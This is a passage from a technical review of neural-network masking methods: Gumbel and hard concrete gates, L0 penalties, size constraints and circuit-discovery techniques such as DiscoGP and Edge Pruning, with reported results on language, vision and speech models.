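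In the main experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A feedforward network and an LSTM, which processes its input step by step, each learned addition twice instead of learning it once and using it for both sums. In the feedforward network, the mask for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1%, the chance level, on the other. When the researchers inverted the mask, deleting every weight that the first sum needed, accuracy was still 94% on the second sum but fell to 20% on the first. In the LSTM, accuracy after inversion was 100% on the second sum and 2% on the first.

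A companion experiment used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication. The two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Weight sharing seemed to depend more on where data entered and left the network than on whether the operations were similar.

The inversion test is stronger evidence than the overlap between masks because it checks directly whether the network can still compute one sum without the weights used for the other. If many subsets of weights can do a job, two masks might differ only because the search happened to find different ones. Csordás and colleagues mostly avoid drawing conclusions from overlap alone because nobody knows how much sharing to expect.

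### DiscoGP: masks on weights and edges together

A mask on weights can leave every connection in place, and a mask on edges can leave every attention head with all its parameters. DiscoGP, a method from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, trains both masks on a frozen language model with hard Gumbel samples. Its loss has three terms:

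- The fidelity term rewards the circuit for giving the original model's answer.
- The completeness term runs the model with the circuit removed, and rewards uniform guessing over the possible answers.
- The sparsity term is the average of σ(log α) over the weights plus the same average over the edges.

Hard samples are especially important for the completeness term because when z is binary, 1 − z is too, so the leftover network is a real subnetwork. With soft gates, an edge at 0.6 in the circuit would also be in the leftover network at 0.4.

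Yu and colleagues ablate with zeros and require the circuit, which they call a *sheaf*, to work alone. On the task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges, averaged over five runs. The circuit had 100% accuracy, and the model without it had 49.2%, which is about chance. Masking only weights gave 98.4% accuracy with 1.87% of the weights, and masking only edges gave 100% with 2.97% of the edges. A greedy ACDC search gave 51.6% with 2.45% of the edges.

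ACDC was at a disadvantage here because it chooses edges by the effect of replacing them with counterfactual activations, whereas the test replaced them with zeros. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu et al., 2024), an earlier version of the work, defends the stricter test by arguing that a counterfactual activation still carries much of the original information. On the name task, the original and counterfactual activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But two prompts that differ only in a name should produce nearly identical activations, and the small difference may hold all the information the task needs.

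Accuracy on factual recall drops for questions not used in the search. GPT-2 small had answered all the questions about capital cities correctly, but the circuit got 91.1% of those used in the search right and only 69.2% of new ones. Yu and colleagues attribute such gaps to models storing different facts in different neurons. If they are right, a mask over individual weights can keep the facts it was trained on and delete others of the same kind.

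Low accuracy after removing DiscoGP's circuit is weak evidence that nothing else in the model can do the task, because the completeness term trains the leftover network to fail. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran DiscoGP's edge search on the name task twice, the second time with an extra penalty on the probability of each edge in the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100% accurate, but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. (Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.) Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46.2%, although more than 90% of the second circuit's edges remained.

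### The same method on speech models

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applies DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into internal representations. These models don't predict words by themselves, so the study adds a small classifier on top for each of six tasks, such as recognising vowels or emotions.

The circuits were small and often more accurate than the full model. A classifier trained on a frozen Wav2Vec 2.0 identified 15 vowels with 55.3% accuracy. Mask training raised accuracy to 85.6% with a circuit containing 3.1% of the weights and 0.6% of the edges. Fine-tuning the model's top two layers gave 77.8%. But on keyword spotting with HuBERT, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 91.4%.

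A circuit that outperforms its model by 30 percentage points does more than reproduce the model's behavior, because choosing which weights to delete is itself a way to train a network. In a control experiment, the speech model and the classifier both had fixed random weights, yet mask training still reached 74.3% on vowels, well above the frozen pretrained model. The study attributes the remaining gap between random and pretrained models to structure learned in pretraining. For Wav2Vec 2.0, that gap was 11 points on vowels and 24 on consonants. There was no such gap on detecting faked speech, where the random model reached 89% and the pretrained one 88.7%.

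Memory limits the method on larger models. With B blocks of H heads each, the number of edge gates grows as H²B² because every head can read from every earlier head. The masks had switched off most of the connections from early blocks to later queries and keys. The study therefore let queries, keys and values read only from the two most recent blocks, which reduces the growth to H²B + HB². Accuracy mostly stayed similar, but on consonants with HuBERT it fell from 79.4% to 71.3%. Restricting the feed-forward blocks in the same way reduced it to 8.3%.

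### Sampling exactly K components

In all these methods, the size of the circuit depends on the penalty weight λ and is known only after training. An extension of the Gumbel-max trick fixes the size in advance. It adds Gumbel noise to every component's gate parameter and keeps the K components with the largest sums, instead of only the largest. Huijben and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to drawing K components one after another without replacement. Every mask has exactly K components, so the penalty and λ are unnecessary.

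Picking the top K is again a hard step. To soften it, call the noisy gate parameters *keys* and repeat two operations K times:

1. Apply a softmax with temperature τ to the keys. This gives a vector μ of positive numbers that add up to 1, a soft version of "the component just picked".
2. Add log(1 − μ) to the keys, which pushes the picked component far down so that the next round picks another.

The soft mask is the sum of the K vectors μ. Suppose three heads have keys of 2, 1 and 0, and K = 2. At τ = 0.1, the first round selects the first head almost entirely. Its key then drops from 2 to about −8, so the second round selects the second head, and the mask is (1.000, 1.000, 0.00005). At τ = 1, the mask is (1.12, 0.62, 0.26). The total is still 2, but the first head is amplified above its normal strength and the other two are partly on. The fixed total therefore guarantees K components only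 when the temperature is low or the samples are hard.

Fixing K suits compression, where hardware or memory limits often determine the size. Circuit researchers usually don't know the right K, so they have to repeat the search for several values.

### Soft against hard on Qwen2.5

*Reservoir of Importance* (Dinh, Ta et al., 2026) used this recursion to prune the Qwen2.5 language models, keeping exactly two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can run faster. An earlier method, MaskLLM, learns one parameter for each of the six ways to choose two weights from four, while the recursion needs only four parameters, one per weight. To keep four weights out of eight, MaskLLM would need 70 parameters and the recursion 8.

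The models' weights stayed frozen while the masks trained for 2,000 steps on about two billion tokens. Over the first 1,500 steps, Dinh and colleagues lowered τ from 1 to 0.05 and the second temperature, which controls exploration, from 1 to 0.002. At 0.002, a difference of 0.01 between two gate parameters is scaled up to 5, which gives odds of about 150 to 1, so the sampling is almost deterministic by the end.

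They then compared soft samples with hard ones trained by straight-through gradients. The table shows perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | unpruned | 12.59 | 63.68% |
| | soft | 21.27 | 55.04% |
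| | straight-through | 30.58 | 53.10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | unpruned | 12.32 | 66.73% |
| | soft | 19.37 | 58.02% |
| | straight-through | 23.75 | 55.26% |

The soft version did better on both measures for both models, which Dinh and colleagues attribute to the bias of the straight-through gradient. This agrees with the result of Jang and colleagues. Because the weights here could not adapt to fractional gates, it also removes such adaptation as a possible explanation for the earlier result.

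It is less clear that soft samples would also work better in circuit search. A fractional gate on a weight only shrinks that weight, whereas a fractional gate on an edge with counterfactual ablation mixes activations from two prompts. The final temperatures were low enough to make the soft masks nearly binary before training ended, so little changed when Dinh and colleagues rounded them. The temperature schedule had a large effect. On the 1.5B model, lowering both temperatures linearly instead of exponentially, to the same final values, raised the soft version's perplexity from 21.27 to 27.04, an increase equal to more than half of its lead over the straight-through version.

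## The hard concrete distribution and the expected L0 penalty

Soft Gumbel samples never switch a component fully off, so an L0 penalty would count every component as kept. In 2017 Louizos and colleagues avoided this with the *hard concrete* gate, which stretches the range of a binary concrete gate slightly past 0 and 1, then clips samples back to between 0 and 1, so that many equal exactly 0 or 1.

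### Sampling a gate

Each sample takes three steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute the binary concrete sample s = σ((logit u + log α)/β).
2. Stretch s from (0, 1) to a wider interval (γ, ζ), where γ is below 0 and ζ is above 1: s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ.
3. Clip the result: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Here β is the temperature, usually written τ in Gumbel methods. Louizos and colleagues set β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, and *Compresso* (2023), a method for pruning language models, describes these values as common practice. With these values, the second step is s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1. Any s below 1/12 becomes 0, and any s above 11/12 becomes 1.

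The table shows four draws for a gate with log α = 0. The last column is the slope of z with respect to log α, which backpropagation multiplies by the slope of the loss with respect to z.

| u | s | stretched value s̄ | gate z | slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 | 0 |

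### The probability of an exact zero

The gate is zero when s is at or below −γ/(ζ − γ), which is 1/12 with the usual settings. To find how often this happens, take the logit of both sides. The logit of s is (logit u + log α)/β, and the logit of the threshold simplifies to log(−γ/ζ). The gate is therefore zero when

logit u ≤ β log(−γ/ζ) − log α

Since logit u is below any number x with probability σ(x), the probability of a zero is σ(β log(−γ/ζ) − log α). The probability that the gate is open, meaning above zero, is the remainder:

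P(z > 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the exact expected number of open gates, and the expected L0 penalty is λ times this sum. With the usual settings, each gate contributes λ · σ(log α + 1.60) to the penalty. The penalty has a smooth derivative that can be computed without sampling or running the model.

The expected L0 penalty contains log(−γ/ζ), and the minus sign is easy to omit. Botteghi and Fasel's step-by-step tutorial, *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024), prints the term as log(γ/ζ), the logarithm of a negative number. *CLOSURE* (2026), which uses these gates to find anomalies in time series, derives the penalty correctly. It also notes that P(z > 0) is not the probability that a connection is physically real, and that an open gate can still multiply a coefficient of zero.

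### Half-open and nearly closed gates

The same formulas give the full distribution of a gate at any log α. The table compares log α = 0 with log α = −4. Its last two rows show how fast the penalty and the average gate value rise with log α.

| | log α = 0 | log α = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at exactly 0 | 16.8% | 91.7% |
| Samples between 0 and 1 | 66.4% | 7.9% |
| Samples at exactly 1 | 16.8% | 0.4% |
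| Penalty | 0.83λ | 0.083λ |
| Slope of the penalty | 0.14λ | 0.076λ |
| Slope of the average gate value | 0.22 | 0.023 |

A hard concrete gate with log α = 0 takes a value strictly between 0 and 1 in about two thirds of samples. Its average value is 0.5, but its expected L0 penalty is 83% of the maximum, because the penalty is the same for a gate value of 0.1 as for a value of 1.

A clipped sample passes no loss gradient to log α, because a tiny change in log α leaves it clipped. At log α = −4, the loss therefore affects log α in only about one step in 13, while the penalty pushes it down at every step. Between log α = 0 and log α = −4, the penalty's slope only roughly halves, while the slope of the average gate value falls almost tenfold.

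This makes it difficult for a closed gate to reopen. Suppose the loss rises linearly as a gate closes, by a total of G. With coin-flip gates, the average gradient would raise the gate parameter whenever G exceeds λ, which is the correct threshold. With hard concrete gates, the threshold is 0.64λ at log α = 0 and 3.3λ at log α = −4. It is higher at −4 because an open gate there has an average value of 0.28, so it recovers less than a third of the component's benefit while incurring the full penalty. A component with G = 2λ should be kept, and its log α would rise from 0, but if noise early in training pushed log α down to −4, it would keep falling.

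Louizos and colleagues acknowledged that clipping makes the gradients sparse, but thought this would not matter because networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which also have zero slope for negative inputs, train well. The comparison is imperfect because a ReLU receives many different inputs in each batch, some of which usually activate it, whereas they drew only one sample of each gate per batch.

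For this reason, Lemaire, Achkar and Jodoin (2018), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization*, avoided starting with most gates closed. To keep an image classifier within a size budget, they used a barrier, a penalty that grows to infinity as the network approaches the limit. A standard barrier requires the network to be within its budget from the first step. Most filters would then rarely be on, so they would get little gradient and train very slowly. Lemaire and colleagues instead started with a budget equal to the full network's size and tightened it during training.

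Other temperatures and stretch intervals change how often samples are fractional. *BFHD* (2026), a method for combining different clinical assessments, uses a temperature of 1/8 and stretches the gate to (−1, 2). At log α = 0, about 96% of its samples are exactly 0 or 1, so the forward pass is almost binary, but only about 4% of samples pass a gradient from the loss to the gate parameters. *BFHD* also trains the gates with a higher learning rate than the rest of the network, and reports that a single rate made the gating unstable or damaged the network.

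### Why Louizos and colleagues rejected the alternatives

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* first rejects REINFORCE, an unbiased gradient estimator, because its estimates vary so much that it needs control variates. These correction terms require an auxiliary model or several evaluations of the network.

They rejected straight-through gradients as biased, because the backward pass skips the step function. *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016) had used these gradients to train random binary gates on weights, and they worked best in its experiments, as they had in those of Bengio and colleagues. The objection also applies partly to hard concrete gates. Their gradient is unbiased for the smoothed objective they optimise, but that objective averages over many fractional gates, which the final mask does not contain.

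Plain concrete gates never reach zero. Louizos and colleagues wanted to skip the computation of closed components during training, which is possible only if the gate is exactly 0. Exact zeros are also useful in a circuit search on a frozen model, because a gate at 0 replaces the component's output completely and one at 0.01 does not.

The method works with any continuous noise distribution for which one can compute the probability of falling below 0. Louizos and colleagues chose the binary concrete because, at temperatures below 1, its samples cluster near 0 and 1. A clipped Gaussian has a single peak, so they considered it a poor approximation of an on/off choice. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) nevertheless switched to Gaussian noise to select a model's input variables, and reports that this reduced the variance of the gradients and made the selection more stable.

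### From small networks to large ones

In the first experiments, a network for classifying handwritten digits shrank from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons to 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33, with an error of 1.8%. A wide residual network, an image classifier whose layers add their output to their input, had an error of 3.83% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The same network trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had an error of 3.89%.

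The method performed much worse on the larger networks that Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*. Their study, which covered more than 4,000 training runs, compared it with magnitude pruning, which gradually removes the weights closest to zero, and with variational dropout, which learns a noise level for each weight and removes the noisiest ones. Each weight had its own gate, and the weights trained along with the gates.

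On a Transformer that translates English into German, hard concrete gates and variational dropout gave the best models at low to moderate sparsity (the share of weights removed), but magnitude pruning was better at high sparsity. The gates seemed to have an advantage because they could prune some layers more than others, while magnitude pruning removed the same fraction from every layer. Magnitude pruning also trained 1.24 times faster than the gated model.

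The method failed on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Gale and colleagues tried four starting dropout rates, 20 penalty weights for each, and four combinations of other regularisers. Across hundreds of runs, the network either kept its full accuracy with nothing pruned, or became sparse and did no better than guessing. Training went fairly normally until the L0 penalty began to fall, and then accuracy collapsed. Doubling the training time, changing the temperature and starting with much higher dropout rates did not help.

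Gale and colleagues also found that sparsity during training could disappear afterwards. The original rule for fixing the gates after training leaves out the noise, and with the usual settings it removes a weight only if its gate was zero in more than 69% of samples. Their wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-10, was about as sparse during training as the original, but its final version had no zero weights.

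### What went wrong with residual networks

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, traced the failure to the training set-up. They first reproduced it on a wide residual network. With the original learning rate of 0.1 for the gate parameters, the gates barely moved from their starting distribution, and 99.84% of the weights remained.

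These gates started at log α = 0.85, where 92% of samples are nonzero, and log α has to fall below −1.60 before more than half of the samples are zero. Raising the learning rate for the gates to 6, while keeping it at 0.1 for the weights, let the gates spread out and settle near 0 or 1.

The faster gates then pruned too much because of weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the original formulation, the decay term for a weight w is P(z > 0) · w², so training can reduce it by shrinking the weight or by closing its gate. In one run, about 60% of the gates in a layer closed, when the target was 30%. Gallego-Posada and colleagues applied the stop-gradient operation to P(z > 0) in this term so that weight decay no longer affected the gates, and the fraction that closed was then close to the target.

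With gates on single weights in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, low learning rates again produced no sparsity. At higher rates, the network stayed dense for a long time, then suddenly became sparse and lost much of its accuracy, as Gale and colleagues had seen. Gallego-Posada and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients were the cause, because the gradient for such a gate comes from one weight on one batch, while a gate on a whole filter combines information from many weights. Switching the gates' optimiser to Adam solved the problem.

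This explanation fits the results of Gale and colleagues. The method worked on the Transformer, which they trained with Adam, and failed on ResNet-50, which they trained using gradient descent with momentum. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two networks differ in many other ways, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues left open whether Adam alone would have been enough. Freezing the model removes the weight decay problem, because the model's weights aren't trained, but slow gates and noisy gradients can still occur.

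### Choosing a size instead of a penalty weight

Even when training works, λ gives poor control over how many components remain. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with λ at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and between 84% and 85% of the gates stayed open each time. At 0.1, 74% stayed open, and at 1, every gate in some layer closed and the network stopped working. In a separate test on a small network, a bisection search needed at least six full training runs to find a λ that left between 49% and 51% of the gates open. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, repeats this search to illustrate how laborious tuning can be.

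Their alternative is to fix the size and let training find λ. Let d be the expected fraction of gates that are open, which the closed-form penalty provides, and let ε be the largest fraction allowed. Training then minimises

loss + λ · (d − ε)

with respect to the weights and gate parameters, and after each step updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (d − ε))

where η is a small learning rate. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, with λ as the multiplier. As long as too many gates are open, λ keeps rising and the pressure to close them grows. Once d falls below ε, λ starts to come down. The extra cost is negligible, because d requires no run of the model.

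In the ResNet-18 experiment, for example, η was 0.0008, an epoch had 1,000 steps, and 92% of the gates were open at the start. With a target of 50%, λ would rise from 0 to about 0.34 in the first epoch if the share of open gates stayed at 92%. After training, 50.5% of the gates were open.

By the time the network reaches its target, λ is large and continues to close gates for a while. To prevent this, Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset λ to 0 whenever the constraint holds. The ordinary update to λ adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. As another remedy, *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) adds a term proportional to the current violation and tests this on networks with hard concrete gates.

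With these changes, the method worked on ResNet-50. The table shows the error on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, when every layer has the same target. The unpruned network's error was 23.90%.

| Target share of filters kept | Hard concrete gates with constraints | Magnitude pruning plus 20 epochs of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.97% | 24.68% |
| 70% | 26.98% | 26.14% |
| 50% | 27.89% | 29.16% |
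| 30% | 31.71% | 34.74% |

The gates did better than magnitude pruning under heavy pruning, but slightly worse when most filters were kept. A single constraint for the whole network lowered the gated network's error further, to 29.65% at the 30% target, because the search could determine which layers to prune. These experiments put gates on whole filters, so they don't directly overturn Gale and colleagues' result for single weights. With single-weight gates on ResNet-18, magnitude pruning was better at targets of 20%, 10% and 5%. At the 1% target, the error was 69.0% with magnitude pruning and 47.2% with gates, but the gated network kept 1.9% of its weights.

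### What a constraint can and cannot do

A constraint on the number of components can select sizes that no fixed λ would. Suppose a task uses two components, and the loss is 1 with neither, 0.8 with one and 0 with both. With a penalty of λ per component, the totals are 1, 0.8 + λ and 2λ. Keeping one beats keeping neither only if λ is below 0.2, and beats keeping both only if λ is above 0.8, so no λ makes one component the best choice. A limit of one component rules out keeping both, so the best choice is to keep one, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.8.

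But a limit on the *expected* number of components kept can leave gate probabilities between 0 and 1. In the same example, two gates that are each on half the time keep one component on average, with an expected loss of 0.65. Always keeping one component gives a loss of 0.8, so minimizing the loss would favor the two half-on gates, which don't specify a subset. With a fixed λ, some best solution always has every probability at 0 or 1, but the constraint removes that guarantee.

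### Size targets in language models

Language-model pruning adopted a similar approach early. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019), in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, noticed that the same λ could produce very different model sizes after slight changes to the learning rate or pruning schedule. They factorised each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and put a hard concrete gate on each piece. Their penalty was

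λ₁ · (d − t) + λ₂ · (d − t)²

where d is now the expected size and t the target size. Training raises the penalty with respect to λ₁ and λ₂ while lowering the total loss with respect to everything else. Unlike a maximum, this equation penalises a model for being too small as well as too large, and λ₁ can become negative and push gates open. The squared term strengthens the pull when the size is far from the target. Wang and colleagues also moved the target gradually from no pruning to the final level. On a large word-level language model, they removed half the parameters for an increase of 0.8 in perplexity.

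*Compresso* and *DRPruning* (2024) use the same two-term penalty. *DRPruning* prunes layers, attention heads and feed-forward units together. It typically gives the masks a higher learning rate than the weights, and keeps the highest-scoring components at the end.

*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* keeps the size target but removes the noise from the masks. It argues that random masks slow convergence, and that fixing them after training produces a different network from the ones that ran during training. The method instead computes two numbers for each component from a gate parameter m. The first is max(0, m), which multiplies the component's output in the forward pass, so a component can run at 0.58 or 1.23 times its normal strength. The second is a score used in the size penalty, a stretched and clipped sigmoid of m that grows steeper during training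 until the penalty amounts to a count of the components kept. An extra term, proportional to the score times one minus the score, pushes intermediate scores towards 0 or 1. Being able to rescale components is useful for compression, because engineers can multiply the final values into the weights. It would be a drawback in a circuit search, since the circuit could rely on components at strengths that the original model never uses.

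## Hard concrete gates in circuit search

Circuit researchers put hard concrete gates on a frozen model, so the weights cannot adapt when a gate mixes a component's output with its replacement. A compression mask succeeds if the smaller network is accurate, but a circuit mask is meant to identify the components that the original model uses for the task, and it can score well even when it identifies the wrong ones.

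The claim also depends on the type of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in testing a circuit's faithfulness (how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour), such as whether to ablate whole components or single edges. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices, and seemingly minor changes often altered a circuit's measured faithfulness significantly. A gate search has to fix these choices before training, so it finds a circuit for one type of ablation.

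Interpretability researchers were using hard concrete gates by 2020. Earlier researchers had trained new models to work from masked inputs, minimising the task loss under a limit on L0. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) instead takes an existing model and minimises L0 under a limit on the change in the model's performance. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) starts with every gate open and describes this as essential for learning, which makes sense because a closed hard concrete gate rarely gets a gradient.

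### Subnetwork probing: gates on BERT's weights

Researchers often test whether a language model has learned grammar by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's activations. But the probe itself may learn the grammar. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) instead searches for a subset of BERT's own weights that performs the task when the remaining weights are set to zero.

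A gate could cover anything from one weight to a whole weight matrix, but in the main experiments each gate covered one neuron's weights. The loss was the task's classification loss plus λ times the average probability that a gate is open. Cao and colleagues kept λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily to 1 over the next half, then held it there. They used the usual range for the gates and a learning rate of 0.2. They also trained an output layer alongside the gates so that it could adapt to the mask, at a learning rate 4,000 times lower.

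Cao and colleagues adopted the hard concrete distribution from Louizos and colleagues without comparing it with alternatives. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) justifies using it to mask language models on the grounds that straight-through gradients are biased.

Cao and colleagues also ran the search on copies of BERT with random weights. A good probe should score high on the real model and low on the random ones. The table compares their subnetworks with a conventional probe that has one hidden layer. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

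| Task | Method | Pre-trained BERT | Random weights, real word embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | conventional probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | conventional probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | conventional probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

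The subnetworks did better than the conventional probe on the real model in all three tasks. They should do worse on the random models, but they were clearly worse only for named entities with all weights random. For parts of speech they were slightly better even on random models, so mask training can partly build an ability that the model lacks. A stronger penalty made this harder. Setting the maximum λ to 25 lowered the named-entity score to 3.4 on the fully random model, but also lowered it to 72.3 on the real one.

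### Gates on heads and feed-forward blocks

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing as a baseline for ACDC, their greedy search. They removed the output layer and replaced the classification loss with the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. They also moved the gates from weights to the outputs of components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so that a closed gate could insert an activation from an altered prompt. They kept the method's gate distribution without giving a separate reason for it. They used 32 values of λ between 0.01 and 250 to get circuits of different sizes.

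Each method's score measured how well it distinguished between edges inside and outside the circuits that researchers had found by hand. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Gates, altered prompts | ACDC, altered prompts | Gates, zeros | ACDC, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.428 | 0.906 |
| Comparing years | 0.806 | 0.853 | 0.163 | 0.701 |
| Choosing the right name | 0.823 | 0.869 | 0.486 | 0.539 |

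With altered prompts, ACDC was slightly ahead on all three tasks. The comparison put the gates at a disadvantage because they select components, and the scoring counted every edge between two kept components as kept. But ACDC also led when Conmy and colleagues scored components instead of edges. With zero ablation, the gates did much worse, though some of the drop may come from the scoring, which uses worst-case values between the circuit sizes tested. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are not fully reliable.

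Conmy and colleagues also shuffled the weights of a small model and used each method to search the shuffled model for a circuit that reproduced the original's predictions. Since the shuffled model no longer had the behaviour, a sound method should fail. The gates partly succeeded with zero ablation, and to some extent with altered prompts, so Conmy and colleagues considered them somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. In a toy model where either of two heads was enough, the gates kept one head and several unnecessary components.

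### Edge Pruning

Conmy and colleagues suggested putting the gates on edges. In 2024, Li and Janson did this as a baseline for a new estimator, and Bhaskar and colleagues did it in their method, *Edge Pruning*.

With gates on edges, components can no longer share one running sum of earlier outputs, because each needs its own version. The input to component i becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

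where yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j on the real prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on the altered one. The program therefore has to store every earlier output separately, which takes a lot of memory.

Bhaskar and colleagues say they chose hard concrete gates because the L0 penalty is not differentiable. They use the standard stretch, and their loss adds the KL divergence from the full model to the two-term size penalty from language-model pruning. Training takes 3,000 steps, and the target sparsity rises steadily for the first 2,500. Runs usually end slightly below the target, so for very sparse circuits they set it above 100%.

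Edge gates alone tended to leave too many edges in place. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second gate to each component and multiplied it by the gates on that component's outgoing edges, so that closing that one gate removes many edges at once. When the component's gate is 0, the edge gates it multiplies get no gradient from the KL loss, but the size target can still lower them.

Edge Pruning's largest improvement over earlier methods was on the name task with 30 sentence templates. Its circuit, with 98.8% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed, which had 2.65 times as many edges. On two simpler tasks, including a single-template version of the name task, the methods performed similarly except in the sparsest circuits. Edge Pruning also perfectly recovered the known circuits of two tiny compiled transformers, using zero ablation. One of them needed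 6,000 steps because the strength of the size penalty was hard to tune.

With 200 training examples and 96.6% of edges removed, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes. ACDC took over five hours and reached 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 from choosing between the two names at random. Ranking the edges once by attribution took 21 seconds but gave a divergence of 3.47. These results reversed the ranking from 2023, when ACDC outperformed gates on whole components.

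Edge Pruning took only 51 minutes with 100,000 examples. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC, objects that the time barely grows with the size of the dataset because the number of steps is fixed. This is correct, but it doesn't undermine the comparison at 100,000 examples, since 3,000 steps of 32 examples each cover 96,000 examples, or nearly the whole dataset. With a set of 200 examples, the same schedule goes through the data 480 times.

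### CodeLlama-13B and the question of overlap

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which is over 100 times larger than the models usually studied with automated circuit search at the time. The model's task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They searched for one circuit using prompts with only an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

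| Prompt | Edges kept, of 3,872,820 | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1,041 | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits were nearly as accurate as the model, but gave a different answer from it on about one example in ten. They therefore got some questions right that the model got wrong, so their similar accuracy overstates how well they reproduce the model.

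The two CodeLlama circuits shared 653 edges, or 63% of the smaller one. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both prompts. That much overlap is extremely unlikely to occur by chance, but the edges that differ are harder to interpret. On GPT-2 small, they repeated the search with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. The circuits were consistently sparse and faithful, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50% to 70% of all the edges found in either. The two CodeLlama circuits shared 35% by this measure. Without repeated runs on CodeLlama, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the prompts and how much from randomness in the search.

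Bhaskar and colleagues also removed single edges from the GPT-2 circuits and from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, possibly because the full model has backup components that the search discarded.

*Edge Pruning* is still a standard reference point, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to represent methods that search for circuits with continuous edge masks. Later work has focused on its overhead. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that it requires extra memory and changes to the model's architecture, and combines pruning with attribution, as Bhaskar and colleagues had suggested.

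### Gating blocks, heads and neurons together

Edge gates become impractical at the level of neurons because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) returns to gating components, at several levels at once. Each layer of GPT-2 small gets a gate for its attention block, its feed-forward block, each of its 12 heads, each of 768 attention neurons, and each of the feed-forward block's 3,072 hidden and 768 output neurons. The model has about 55,000 gates in total, fewer than twice the number of edges between whole components.

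A closed gate inserts the activation from an altered prompt. Haider and colleagues avoid zeros and averages because they might let the search learn a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. Conmy and colleagues' shuffled-model test supports this concern about zeros.

The loss is

(1 − λ) · (KL divergence + answer loss) + λ · (expected L0 penalty)

The answer loss is positive until the correct answer beats the wrong one by a set margin. It rewards the right answer whether or not the full model is equally confident, so it can make the circuit's behaviour diverge from the model's. Haider and colleagues normalise the L0 penalty within each level so that the many neurons don't dominate it, and choose λ between 0.7 and 0.95. They chose the hard concrete distribution for its "approximately binary behavior" and use the standard gate settings, with a temperature of 0.66.

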